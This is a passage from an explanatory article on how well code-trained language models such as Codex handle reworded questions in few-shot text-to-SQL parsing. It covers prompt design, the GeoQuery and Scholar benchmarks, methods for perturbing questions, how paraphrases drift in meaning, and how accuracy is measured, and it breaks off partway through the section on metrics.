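# Adversarial robustness of code-trained language models in few-shot semantic parsing

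## How a code model turns a question into a query

Semantic parsing translates a natural-language question into a formal expression that a machine can execute, called the question's logical form. It lets people query databases or instruct a calendar assistant in plain English. When the logical form is a query in SQL, the standard database language, researchers call the task text-to-SQL. A semantic parser is robust to the extent that it still produces correct queries when people reword their questions.

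For a long time, researchers built semantic parsers by training a model for that one job. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on source code from GitHub. Codex could write usable SQL after a handful of worked examples, and sometimes after none. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could still do this when the wording changed, in what they describe as the first empirical study of its kind. The Codex they tested was code-davinci-002, a model from 2021–22 that shares only the name Codex with OpenAI's later coding product.

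### One question and its query

Zhuo and colleagues illustrate their tests with a question from a benchmark on US geography: "what can you tell me about the population of missouri". The database behind it has seven tables. Three of them, with some columns left out, look like this:

```
state (state_name, population, area, capital)
city  (city_name, population, state_name)
river (river_name, length, traverse)
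```

This description of tables, columns and the links between them is the schema. A query that answers the question is short:

```
SELECT population FROM state WHERE state_name = 'missouri'
```

The database engine finds Missouri's row in the table of states and returns the number in the population column. Translating the question into that query is harder than it looks. The words "what can you tell me about" contribute nothing to the query. Two tables have a population column, and the database lists Missouri as both a state and a river. The output must also be valid SQL, since a wrong column name produces an error instead of an answer.

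The query above is an illustration that follows the form of the gold query (the reference translation that a benchmark treats as correct) for "how many people live in new mexico", which Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) reproduce in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*. The same request can be written in many ways in SQL, so most of the accuracies below are execution accuracies, meaning the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query.

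### Training a parser and prompting one

The conventional way to build a parser is to collect pairs of questions and queries and train a model to reproduce the queries. One large collection, SMCalFlow, has 133,821 training pairs, each matching an utterance from a dialogue with a digital assistant to a program that can be checked by hand. Shin and Van Durme (2021) used it for their experiments in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*. A new database usually needs new pairs, written by people who know both the database and its query language.

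In-context learning skips the training. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and the model continues that text. Zhuo and colleagues write the procedure as

$$y' = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{T}$ is the schema, $\mathcal{M} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ is the set of $N$ example pairs, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The parser outputs $y'$, the query in $\mathcal{Y}$ with the highest probability given $x$, $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ under $\theta$. The setting is called zero-shot when $N = 0$ and few-shot when there are a few examples, or $n$-shot where the number matters. The semicolon separates $\theta$ from the text the model conditions on. Conventional training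 uses example pairs to change $\theta$, but here they are only part of that text, and $\theta$ stays fixed.

The model learns nothing permanent from the examples in its prompt, but in a few before-and-after cases that Rajkumar and colleagues print, and call cherry-picked, much of the gain comes from the model picking up the conventions of one database. When asked for the states that border Iowa, zero-shot Codex queried a table named "border", although the table's real name is "border_info". With ten examples in the prompt, including one about the states that border Missouri, it produced the benchmark's query. In another case, the zero-shot query returned a state's name along with the population that the question asked for, and adding examples removed the extra column.

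Rajkumar and colleagues also compared prompting with a trained parser. For the parser they used T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned (trained further) first on Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark covering many databases, and then on the new domain. On the geography benchmark, with up to 40 examples, Codex beat a T5 trained on the same examples by a large margin. On a second benchmark, about academic papers, T5 did better when neither model had any examples, and Codex did better with five and with ten. But when T5 had the full training sets, it reached 85.7% on the geography benchmark (549 pairs) and 87.2% on the academic one (499 pairs). These figures use a stricter variant of execution accuracy. The results favour prompting when labelled pairs are scarce, but not in general.

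### Building the prompt

Zhuo and colleagues took their prompt format from Rajkumar and colleagues. For the Missouri question, with one example pair and simplified SQL, it comes out roughly like this:

```
CREATE TABLE state (
  state_name text, population int, area double, capital text)
/*
2 example rows:
state_name   population   area       capital
alabama      3894000      51700.0    montgomery
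alaska       401800       591000.0   juneau
*/
(the other tables follow in the same way)

-- Using valid SQLite, answer the following questions for the tables provided above.
-- which state is kalamazoo in
SELECT state_name FROM city WHERE city_name = 'kalamazoo';
-- what can you tell me about the population of missouri
SELECT
```

Except for the line in brackets, all of this could appear in a programmer's SQL file, with the English written as comments. It is formatted this way so that a model trained on a great many such files only has to continue this one.

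The prompt opens with the CREATE TABLE statements, the commands that would build the database. They give the name and type of each column and mark the foreign keys, the columns that link one table to another. Each statement is followed by a few rows of real data, which show how values are written in the database. State names here are in lower case, so by default a search for "Missouri" would find nothing. The instruction, the example pairs and the new question come next. The prompt ends with the word SELECT, so that the model starts in the middle of a query and is less likely to add commentary.

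Rajkumar and colleagues measured how parts of the prompt affect accuracy, using Spider's development questions and no example pairs. The largest Codex model got 8.3% right when given only the question, 59.9% when the CREATE TABLE statements were added, and 67.0% when three rows per table were also included. With ten rows per table, accuracy fell to 63.3%. *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (2023), a later study that also used Codex, used three rows because of this result. Zhuo and colleagues give the number of rows only as "X", so anyone rebuilding their prompt has to guess it.

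Their default was to draw the example pairs at random from the benchmark's training questions and use the same set for every test question. Shin and Van Durme instead retrieved the 20 training questions most similar to each test question and built a new prompt from them. A fixed set is simpler and makes it easier to isolate the effect of a given prompt, but it includes an example resembling the test question only by chance.

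The remaining settings govern how text comes out. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole query is a product:

$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}; \theta) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}; \theta)$$

At each step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a temperature $\tau$ turns the scores into probabilities:

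$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability. Zhuo and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0, so Codex always chose the most likely next token. They capped the output at 200 tokens and stopped generation at a semicolon, a blank line, a double hyphen or a hash sign. Without such stops, the model would finish the Missouri query, then generate new questions as comments and write queries to answer them.

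The formula defines the output as the most likely query overall. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss that query because a less likely early token may lead to a much more likely continuation. Beam search comes closer by keeping several partial outputs at once, and a grammar can block invalid tokens during decoding. Shin and Van Durme tested both methods with Codex, which translated questions about a calendar into formal programs. Greedy decoding scored 0.73, beam search with five candidates scored 0.80, and adding the grammar raised the score to 0.86. Zhuo and colleagues do not report using either method, so some of the failures they count may come from the search rather than the model's understanding of the question.

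The prompt and the answer must together fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The Codex version that Rajkumar and colleagues used had a window of 4,096 tokens. The space left after including the schema was enough for 40 example pairs for the geography database, but only 10 for the database of academic papers, which has a more complex schema and longer queries. Zhuo and colleagues, using a later Codex version, went up to 50 pairs for the geography database but also stopped at 10 for the academic one because of the size of its schema. Their two benchmarks therefore differ in how many examples the model could be given as well as in subject matter.

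### Why training on code helps

Because SQL is code, training on code should help a model write it, and the effect appears to be large. Rajkumar and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 and Codex models the same prompt of CREATE TABLE statements. GPT-3 answered 26.3% of Spider's development questions correctly, and Codex answered 59.9%. They presume that the two models are the same size, in which case the code training would explain most of the gap, but they warn readers not to rely on that guess.

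Shin and Van Durme tested for the effect more directly. Earlier work with GPT-3 had found that the model parses better if it writes a canonical utterance, a sentence in a small, controlled subset of English, instead of the formal program. A grammar then converts the utterance into the program mechanically. For the question "which meeting has the earliest end time", the canonical utterance is "meeting that has the smallest end time", and the program is a nested expression in a Lisp-like language. This method suits a model trained mostly on prose, but somebody has to write the grammar for every new domain.

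If code training helps with formal languages as such, Codex should lose less accuracy than GPT-3 when both write the program directly. Shin and Van Durme tested this on two tasks. On the calendar portion of Overnight, a set of questions in eight domains, they ran each program and compared its result with the correct one. On SMCalFlow, the program had to match the reference in structure.

| Task | Model | Controlled English | Formal program |
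|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight Calendar | GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Overnight Calendar | Codex | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SMCalFlow | GPT-3 | 0.340 | 0.245 |
| SMCalFlow | Codex | 0.355 | 0.345 |

GPT-3 scores 13 points lower on the first task and 9.5 points lower on the second when it writes the program directly instead of going through controlled English. Codex scores the same on the first task and one point lower on the second. The samples had only 100 and 200 questions, so the exact tie at 0.86 deserves little weight. On the full evaluation sets, Codex scored 0.785 through controlled English and 0.750 directly on Overnight, averaged over all eight domains, and 0.342 and 0.330 on SMCalFlow. Controlled English keeps a slight edge, probably too slight to justify writing a grammar for it.

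Codex seems to benefit from a general familiarity with nested, formal text. Prior exposure to the target languages is a less likely explanation, because the two Lisp-like languages are specific to these datasets. Codex also beat GPT-3 at the controlled English, which surprised Shin and Van Durme, and familiarity with code-like output cannot explain that result. However, the difference on the calendar task is five questions out of a hundred.

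### GeoQuery, Scholar and the query split

Zhuo and colleagues ran their tests on GeoQuery, a geography benchmark, and Scholar, a benchmark about academic publications. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues cleaned up both datasets and standardized the style of their SQL in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018). GeoQuery has 877 questions from users, which annotators first translated by hand into Prolog; the SQL was added later. Scholar has 817 questions. A program generated its SQL, and users were asked whether the output was right. Scholar's queries use 3.3 tables on average, compared with 1.4 for GeoQuery, so a parser has to join tables far more often.

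In both datasets, many questions correspond to the same query once names such as "texas" are replaced with placeholders. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted 246 distinct queries in GeoQuery and 193 in Scholar, an average of 3.6 and 4.2 questions per query. They therefore questioned the usual practice of assigning each question to the training or test set separately. A parser could be trained on "what states border texas" and tested on "what states border massachusetts", and so score well by recognising a familiar template and filling in the name.

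Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed an alternative, the query split, which puts all questions that share a template into the same randomly chosen set (training, development or test). They also built a simple parser that can only pick a known template and fill its slots. On the old split it scored 57% on GeoQuery and 52% on Scholar. On the query split it scored zero on both, because none of the test templates appeared in training. More capable parsers of the time also did worse on the query split, where the best reached 40% on GeoQuery and none got above 6% on Scholar.

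Zhuo and colleagues used the query split, which has 182 test questions for GeoQuery and 315 for Scholar. The categories in Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' error analysis add up to the same totals, and *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), a comparison of later models on text-to-SQL, reports the same numbers for this split.

If the gold query for the Missouri question has the form given above, the question shares a template with "how many people live in new mexico". That question would be an ideal example for the prompt, but the query split rules it out. Rajkumar and colleagues used the older split for their few-shot tests, so their prompts could contain examples that share a template with the test question, and their accuracies on GeoQuery and Scholar are not comparable with those of Zhuo and colleagues.

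Finegan-Dollak and colleagues pointed out that the old split already measures robustness to wording, since it presents known queries in new phrasings, while the query split measures whether a parser can compose queries it has not met. Altering the questions in a query-split test set therefore tests both abilities at once. If a parser fails on a reworded question in that set, it may have been close to failing on the original, so that a slight change in wording was enough to make it fail.

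### What counts as an adversarial example

Following earlier work on trained parsers, Zhuo and colleagues count an altered question as an adversarial example if human judges agree that it means the same as the original and the parser fails to produce a correct logical form for it. A perturbed question is any altered question, whether or not it meets these conditions.

Zhuo and colleagues list "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?" as a rewording that changed Codex's output. The new query may still have returned the right answer, because two different queries can return the same number. It could also have failed because the rewording introduces a capital M, and a query that searched for "Missouri" would find no match among lower-case names. This explanation is a guess, since Zhuo and colleagues do not print the query that Codex wrote.

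Under the second condition, whether a sentence is an adversarial example also depends on the parser. The same sentence can be an adversarial example for Codex and an ordinary question for T5, or stop being one for Codex when the prompt includes ten more examples. No fixed set of adversarial examples therefore applies to every parser.

The perturbations that Zhuo and colleagues test look much more like what ordinary users type than like targeted attacks. People misspell words, drop articles and phrase the same request in many ways; GeoQuery itself has 3.6 questions per query. The perturbations range from typos to complete rewordings and lower zero-shot Codex's score on GeoQuery by up to 25 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues write of attacks that mislead a model into producing what the attacker wants, but their perturbations do not aim at any particular wrong answer. Users usually want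 the right answer and have nothing to gain from confusing the parser. Deliberate attacks are a concern when one person's text feeds another person's query, or when somebody wants to discredit a service or corrupt the figures in a report.

Adversarial examples are different from SQL injection. In an injection, an attacker enters text that contains fragments of SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a query, so the database executes commands the programmer never intended. Programmers defend against this by handling input safely and limiting what the database account has permission to do. An adversarial example is a legitimate question, containing no SQL, that leads the model to write a valid and permitted query for something other than what the question asked.

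A user who cannot read SQL can easily miss a wrong query, because it may still run without an error. In the Spider tests of Rajkumar and colleagues, 91.6% of Codex's queries were valid SQL, but only 67.0% returned the right result. So for about a quarter of all questions, the query ran but returned something other than the reference answer. Not all of these were real mistakes. Rajkumar and colleagues inspected 100 valid queries that their stricter metric had rejected, and judged 31 to be acceptable readings of the question and the other 69 to be wrong.

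### What became of code-davinci-002

The Codex model that Zhuo and colleagues tested is no longer available. OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down the Codex models three days later, according to its *Deprecations* page. After complaints, it promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. It evidently did so for a while, since OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute outage of the model on 2 June. A July 2023 entry in *Deprecations* gives code-davinci-002 a final shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Microsoft had also offered the model through Azure, and its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* set 14 June 2024 as the end for customers who already had it running. The replacement that OpenAI named in July 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, also had a shutdown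 date, 28 September 2026.

Nobody can therefore rerun the study through either service. Even while the model was available, repeating the study exactly might not have been possible, because Zhuo and colleagues identify their version only as the mid-2022 one, and Rajkumar and colleagues had already cautioned that the models behind OpenAI's interface may change over time. Other researchers can still put the same kinds of question, in the same prompt format, to another model. But AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, written when the shutdown was news, points out that if a newer model gives different results, there is no way to tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

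## Writing perturbed questions that keep their meaning

Repeating the Codex study on another model first requires altered questions that keep their original meaning. Zhuo and colleagues made theirs with seven methods. Five change individual words, and the other two rewrite the whole sentence or add text to its end. The design follows principles that Wang, Xu and colleagues set out in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark that tests language models on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable.

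Applied to the Missouri question, the methods give:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Typos | what can you te11 me about th e population of missouri |
| Random deletion | what can you tell me about population missouri |
| Random swap | what can you tell me missouri the population of about |
| Substitution | what will you tell me about a population of missouri |
| Insertion | what what can you tell me about the exact population of missouri |
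| Rewriting | What information can you provide on Missouri's population? |
| Distraction | (original question) who is who; what is what; when is when; which is which; where is where |

The deletion row is an illustration, and the other six versions come from the study. Zhuo and colleagues report that all seven of their versions changed Codex's output.

### Changing individual words

The typos come from a program that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) describe in *TextBugger*. It can insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key, or replace the word with a near-synonym. In the Missouri question, "te11" has the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and "th e" has an extra space. Zhuo and colleagues altered two words in each question this way.

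Li and colleagues targeted a weakness of many text classifiers, which looked words up in a fixed dictionary and so treated a misspelled word as an unknown one. Codex instead receives a misspelled word as several shorter tokens, from which it can often work out what the user meant. Typos in names are harder for a semantic parser. If someone types "missuori", the parser has to correct the spelling, or the query will search for a state that does not exist. In the example above, both typos are in words that contribute nothing to the query.

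The original TextBugger also tests its changes on a classifier and keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Zhuo and colleagues do not say which model, if any, they used to choose changes, so they may have used only the list of typo types.

Random deletion removes two words. Without "the" and "of", the Missouri question reads like something typed into a search box, which tests whether the parser can handle that clipped style. But the method picks words regardless of whether they matter. Of the 45 possible pairs in the ten-word question, 17 include "population" or "missouri", so about 38% of random deletions would remove something the query needs. Without "missouri", the sensible query returns the population of every state, so the gold query is no longer right.

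Random swap exchanges the positions of two words to test how much the parser relies on word order. The meaning of the Missouri question stays clear after a swap because the question names one place and one quantity, and there is only one plausible way to combine them. But swapping two words in "what is the largest city in the smallest state" can produce "what is the smallest city in the largest state", a grammatical question that needs a different query.

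For substitution and insertion, Zhuo and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks. Substitution replaces two random words with what they call synonyms, and insertion adds the two most probable words at random positions. RoBERTa's training favours words that fit the gap, but a word can fit without having the same meaning, as "Kansas" does in place of "missouri". In the Missouri question, substitution changed "can" to "will" and "the" to "a". Neither replacement is a synonym, though a reader would still know what to look up. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with word vectors, which placed "worst" and "better" close together because the two words appear in similar contexts.

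Inserting "exact" is more doubtful. The sample rows in the prompt suggest that the geography database holds rounded populations, so someone who asks for the exact population of Missouri may want a number that the database does not hold. The gold query is still the best available, so the test item is usable, but the request has changed. Inserting "urban" in the same position would make the gold query wrong.

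### Rewriting the sentence and adding a distraction

Zhuo and colleagues rewrote questions with QuillBot, a commercial paraphrasing tool that earlier work had found effective on semantic parsing data. Rewriting comes closest to what a second user might type, but it changes several things at once. The new Missouri question has a different opening, a possessive in place of "of", a question mark and capital letters. If the parser fails, the tester can't tell which change caused it, and as noted earlier, the capital M alone could be enough.

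The distraction method leaves the question intact and appends text that a reader can ignore. Zhuo and colleagues adapted it from a test that appends a statement that is always true, such as "and true is true", repeated five times. They used question words instead because these are more likely to appear in questions to a database. The additions may look like further questions, in which case a parser's attempt to answer them is an understandable mistake. Wang and colleagues left distractions out of their duplicate-question task because the extra text may affect whether the two questions mean the same, and a perturbed question depends on nearly the same judgement.

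### From twenty candidates to one

Zhuo and colleagues knew that their methods could damage a question, so they filtered the results in two stages. For each question and each method they generated 20 candidates. They scored every candidate with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector $e(x)$ so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

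$$S(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(x') \rVert}$$

They kept the ten candidates with the highest scores, and human experts picked the best one.

Nothing in this filter depends on whether Codex fails. In an attack, by contrast, someone searches for a failure. Li and colleagues define the goal of theirs, in essence, as finding an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

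where $f$ is the model under attack, $y$ is the correct output and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Similarity is only a limit on the search here. Zhuo and colleagues instead made it the basis for selection, which favours the mildest version of each change.

Their test sets are therefore fixed, and the accuracies on them are not worst cases. Codex may answer the chosen version of a question correctly and still fail on one of the 19 discarded versions. An attacker who searched for such failures would probably find larger drops in accuracy than the study reports. However, a fixed set avoids the bias against a model that comes from building the test set out of that model's failures.

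The human stage is hard to assess because Zhuo and colleagues do not say how many experts took part or how often they agreed. The experts also had to choose the best of ten candidates rather than decide whether any was good enough, so the procedure would have produced a test question even if all ten had changed the meaning. They apparently never dropped a question, since Codex's zero-shot accuracies on the seven GeoQuery sets all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 182, the full size of the test set.

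The two benchmarks have 497 test questions between them, so with seven methods and ten candidates each, the experts would have had 34,790 sentences to review. That is possible, but carefully comparing each sentence with its original would have taken weeks. It is also unclear how 20 candidates made with the distraction method would differ, since Zhuo and colleagues describe a single set of phrases to append.

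Wang and colleagues were much stricter. They discarded any word-level change that affected more than 15% of a sentence's words. The Missouri question would have failed this test, since two of its ten words (20%) were changed. Five crowdworkers then labeled each remaining example, and at least four had to agree on the original label. Only about 10% of the generated examples remained. Much of the loss came from automatic filters, including one that removed sentences which failed to mislead all the models under attack. Of the examples that reached the crowdworkers, Wang and colleagues discarded 30–40% for disagreement and another 20–30% because the correct label had changed.

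They also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Before filtering, kappa was higher for TextBugger's typos than for context-aware substitution on all five tasks. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.53 for typos and 0.32 for substitution. People usually recognise a misspelled word, but a substitute that fits the context can leave them unsure what the sentence now means.

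These were classification tasks, where a label can stay correct even when the text changes a fair amount. A complaint about a film is still a complaint if the film's title changes. In semantic parsing, however, changing a name in the question should also change the name in the query. A semantic parsing test therefore needs, if anything, a stricter filter than Wang and colleagues used, but the Codex study used a looser one.

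### Sorting paraphrases by what they change

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected paraphrases more carefully in *Dr.Spider*. They started from Spider's development questions, which often closely match the column names because the people who wrote them knew SQL and could see the schema. To learn how ordinary users, who don't know the column names, might phrase the same requests, Chang and colleagues gave 100 questions to crowdworkers and collected five paraphrases of each. The workers saw a short description of the database instead of its schema.

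Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases were faithful to the original. Chang and colleagues sorted these into nine categories by which words had changed. Some words in a question refer to an SQL keyword ("the highest"), some to a column ("hometown") and some to a value stored in the database ("USA"). A paraphrase can replace these words with synonyms or leave their meaning implicit.

They then used OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model, to produce more paraphrases in each category. The prompt contained five examples from the category, the new question and the parts of the query whose wording had to change. The model generated 20 paraphrases per question, along with explanations of what it had done. They removed unfaithful paraphrases using an inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used rules to remove those that did not fit the category. They kept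 at most five paraphrases per question.

Finally, three annotators who knew SQL reviewed the remaining questions with access to the gold queries. They accepted 63%, or 7,593 perturbed questions, which implies that they reviewed about 12,000. A single annotator decided most cases. All three reviewed a 5% sample, with a kappa of 0.61, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

Chang and colleagues compare the 63% with the 54% of crowdworkers' paraphrases that were faithful, and take the higher figure as a sign that their method works. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the machine's paraphrases had already passed two automatic filters but also had to fit a category. More than a third of the machine's output was still unusable after the filters.

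The main results in *Dr.Spider* cover parsers trained on Spider, but an appendix includes Codex. Chang and colleagues used the same prompt format as Zhuo and colleagues, with three rows per table. They call the model only Codex Davinci, so it may not be the version that Zhuo and colleagues tested. They compare it with Picard, a T5-3B model trained on Spider whose decoding blocks invalid SQL. The figures are execution accuracies in percent, before and after the rewording:

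| What changes | Example | Questions | Picard | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a keyword | "highest number of flights" → "most flights" | 953 | 72.6 → 66.3 | 63.8 → 55.5 |
| Keyword implied by the phrasing | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 399 | 85.0 → 82.7 | 88.5 → 85.2 |
| Synonym for a column | "whose hometown is not" → "who were not born in" | 563 | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 |
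| Column implied by the phrasing | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 579 | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
| Column implied by an attribute | "greatest number of year" → "longest" | 119 | 58.8 → 56.3 | 68.9 → 46.2 |
| Column implied by a value | "cats as pets" → "cats" | 304 | 82.9 → 69.4 | 86.2 → 71.4 |
| Synonym for a value | "USA" → "US" | 506 | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 |
| Several of these at once | "students who are older than 20" → "students over 20" | 1,351 | 74.4 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 53.7 |
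| None of these | sentence reworded, pointers kept | 2,819 | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |
| Average of the nine sets | | | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 |

The average gives the set of 119 questions the same weight as the set of 2,819. If every question counts equally, Codex falls from 74.6% to 62.4%, a somewhat smaller loss.

Codex lost the most, nearly 30 points, when the phrasing only implied the column. Chang and colleagues suggest that it learned much of its English from code comments, where such implicit wording is less common. They admit that this explanation is subjective, because OpenAI had not published the training details. Another, simpler cause may be that "Which teachers" doesn't specify whether the answer should be names, identification numbers or both, so a parser that returns the numbers fails the test even if it found the right teachers.

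The set that keeps all the words pointing to columns and values serves as a control. Picard lost 1.3 points on it and Codex lost 6.9. Rewording alone therefore had little effect on Picard, and its large losses came from changes to those words. Both kinds of change lowered Codex's score. QuillBot's version of the Missouri question would probably belong in this mildest category, because it keeps "population" and the name of the state.

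Chang and colleagues also changed databases and queries. When they renamed columns or stored the same data in a different form, Codex's score fell from 72.6% to 60.7%, while that of Picard, the trained parser, fell further, from 78.9% to 55.0%. Local changes to what the question asks for, such as the eight youngest winners instead of the three youngest, lowered each model's score by less than three points on average.

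Other researchers have since used the same sets. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), three fine-tuned models, each with about seven billion parameters, scored 79–80% when the phrasing implied a keyword, but only 54–60% when a synonym replaced a column name.

### How meaning slips

In a text-to-SQL test, a perturbed question keeps its meaning if the gold query is still the correct translation. This criterion is narrower than the one in ordinary conversation, where two sentences mean the same if they serve the same purpose. The wording "a population of missouri" passes even though its meaning in English has drifted, while a natural and fluent rewording can fail.

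Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, print an example of such a failure. They had GPT-5 paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and kept the paraphrases whose vectors were close enough to those of the originals. One Spider question was "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" A paraphrase that passed the filter was "From how many unique countries do singers with an age greater than 20 hail?" Suppose the database contains four singers:

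```
name     country       age
Anna     France        25
Bruno    France        31
Chloe    Netherlands   43
Dan      Japan         19
```

The gold query for the original is

```
SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM singer WHERE Age > 20
```

and it returns France and the Netherlands. The paraphrase needs

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT Country) FROM singer WHERE Age > 20
```

which returns the number 2. The model under test wrote this second query. It answered the question in front of it correctly, and the test counted the answer as wrong because it differed from the result of the gold query. Safarzadeh and colleagues present the case as a meaning-preserving paraphrase that the model could not handle.

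Another paraphrase of the same question exposed a real error. For "What are the unique countries of singers who are older than 20?", the model left out DISTINCT, so its query would list France twice. Both cases lower accuracy by the same amount, and telling them apart requires reading the questions and queries.

Human reviewers missed the same error in *Dr.Spider*. To illustrate synonyms for values, Chang and colleagues pair "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" with "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights". The intended change is from "10" to "ten", but the paraphrase also asks for a count of airlines instead of a list. The annotators did catch many other errors. For example, they rejected "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a paraphrase of a question that asked for song titles and singer names.

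A little arithmetic gives the size of the problem. Suppose a share $d$ of the perturbed questions has drifted so far that the gold query is wrong, and a parser answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly as worded. The test marks its correct answers to the drifted questions as errors, so the measured accuracy is about

$$(1 - d)\,a$$

If $a$ is 80% and $d$ is 15%, the measured accuracy is 68%. Rewording appears to have lowered the parser's accuracy by 12 points, even though it had no effect.

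The 15% is plausible. Safarzadeh and colleagues had annotators compare 300 of their paraphrases with the originals, and the annotators judged "over 85%" of them equivalent. That leaves up to 45 pairs with some change in meaning. Not every such change affects the query, so $d$ could be well below 15%. Like the Codex study, theirs reports no figures for agreement between annotators.

Drift can also raise a score. One question in *SPENCE* asks about the active and closed District Community Day Schools in a Californian county, but all ten paraphrases listed ask about schools in general. GPT-5 had the gold query in its prompt, and may have copied the omission from there. If so, models would be more likely to be marked correct on the paraphrases than on the original. The question comes from the BIRD benchmark, where most models did slightly better on the closest paraphrases than on the original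 questions. A single example can't show how much of that gain came from drift.

Giving the paraphraser the gold query is meant to keep the question's meaning from drifting. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth also did this in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025). *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends it over naive paraphrasing, which can change the tables and columns a question refers to. The singer example shows that providing the gold query doesn't always prevent drift. It can also make questions less natural. One original question mentions an elementary school district, but several of its paraphrases in *SPENCE* refer to "a DOC value of 52", the database's code for that type of district, which few users would know.

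### What a tester has to choose

Word-level changes take almost no effort to produce, and each method alters one thing, so a loss of accuracy is easier to trace. But they are not very realistic, since people hardly ever swap words like "about" and "missouri". For a service with real users, a tester would probably learn more from typos in names and from whole-sentence paraphrases. Sorting these the way Chang and colleagues sorted theirs would help the tester identify the cause of a failure.

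People write paraphrases with wording that a tester would not think of, but nearly half of those from crowdworkers may be unusable. Machines produce far more paraphrases, but Chang and colleagues needed about five days on eight graphics processors to generate theirs, and people still had to review roughly 12,000 sentences. Newer models write more fluently, which helps with garbled output but less with changes in meaning. GPT-5, for example, turned a request for a list into a request for a count in a fluent sentence.

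Saving money does the most harm at the checking stage. A similarity score costs almost nothing and can filter out nonsense, but it is a poor guide to whether the question now calls for a different query. Crowdworkers can judge English, and *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used them to filter a test set for trained parsers. But they can't be expected to notice that a rewording calls for a different column or a count. That check needs someone who reads SQL and has the schema and the gold query at hand.

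GeoQuery is small enough for an expert to check every perturbed question against its gold query. Seven methods applied to 182 questions produce 1,274 perturbed questions, which would take one expert about eleven hours at half a minute each. A second expert would double the total working time but make it possible to report agreement. Both experts should be free to reject a question outright, even if that leaves some methods with fewer than 182 questions.

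## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

With a set of perturbed questions ready, a tester needs a rule for when a query counts as correct. The simplest rule is exact match, which requires the generated query to be identical to the gold query. For $N$ questions with gold queries $Q_i$ and generated queries $\hat{Q}_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{Q}_i = Q_i]$$

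where the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Two queries that list the same conditions in a different order return the same rows, yet exact match scores the generated one 0, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* notes. The same happens to this answer to the Missouri question, which merely gives the table a short name:

```
SELECT s.population FROM state AS s WHERE s.state_name = 'missouri'
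```

A parser trained on a benchmark learns its style from hundreds of gold queries, but a prompted parser sees only a few or none. Zhuo and colleagues reject exact match because a prompted parser's output may not follow the benchmark's naming conventions. Exact match could also overstate the loss of accuracy in a robustness test, because a new wording may lead the model to write an equivalent query in another form, which would be marked wrong.

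Spider uses a more lenient version. It splits each query into clauses and compares them as sets, so that order no longer matters, as *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) explains. But this still compares how the queries are written. Two ways of asking for the largest state have different clauses:

```
SELECT state_name FROM state ORDER BY area DESC LIMIT 1
SELECT state_name FROM state WHERE area = (SELECT MAX(area) FROM state)
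```

Execution accuracy avoids the problem by running both queries on the benchmark's database $D$ and comparing the results:

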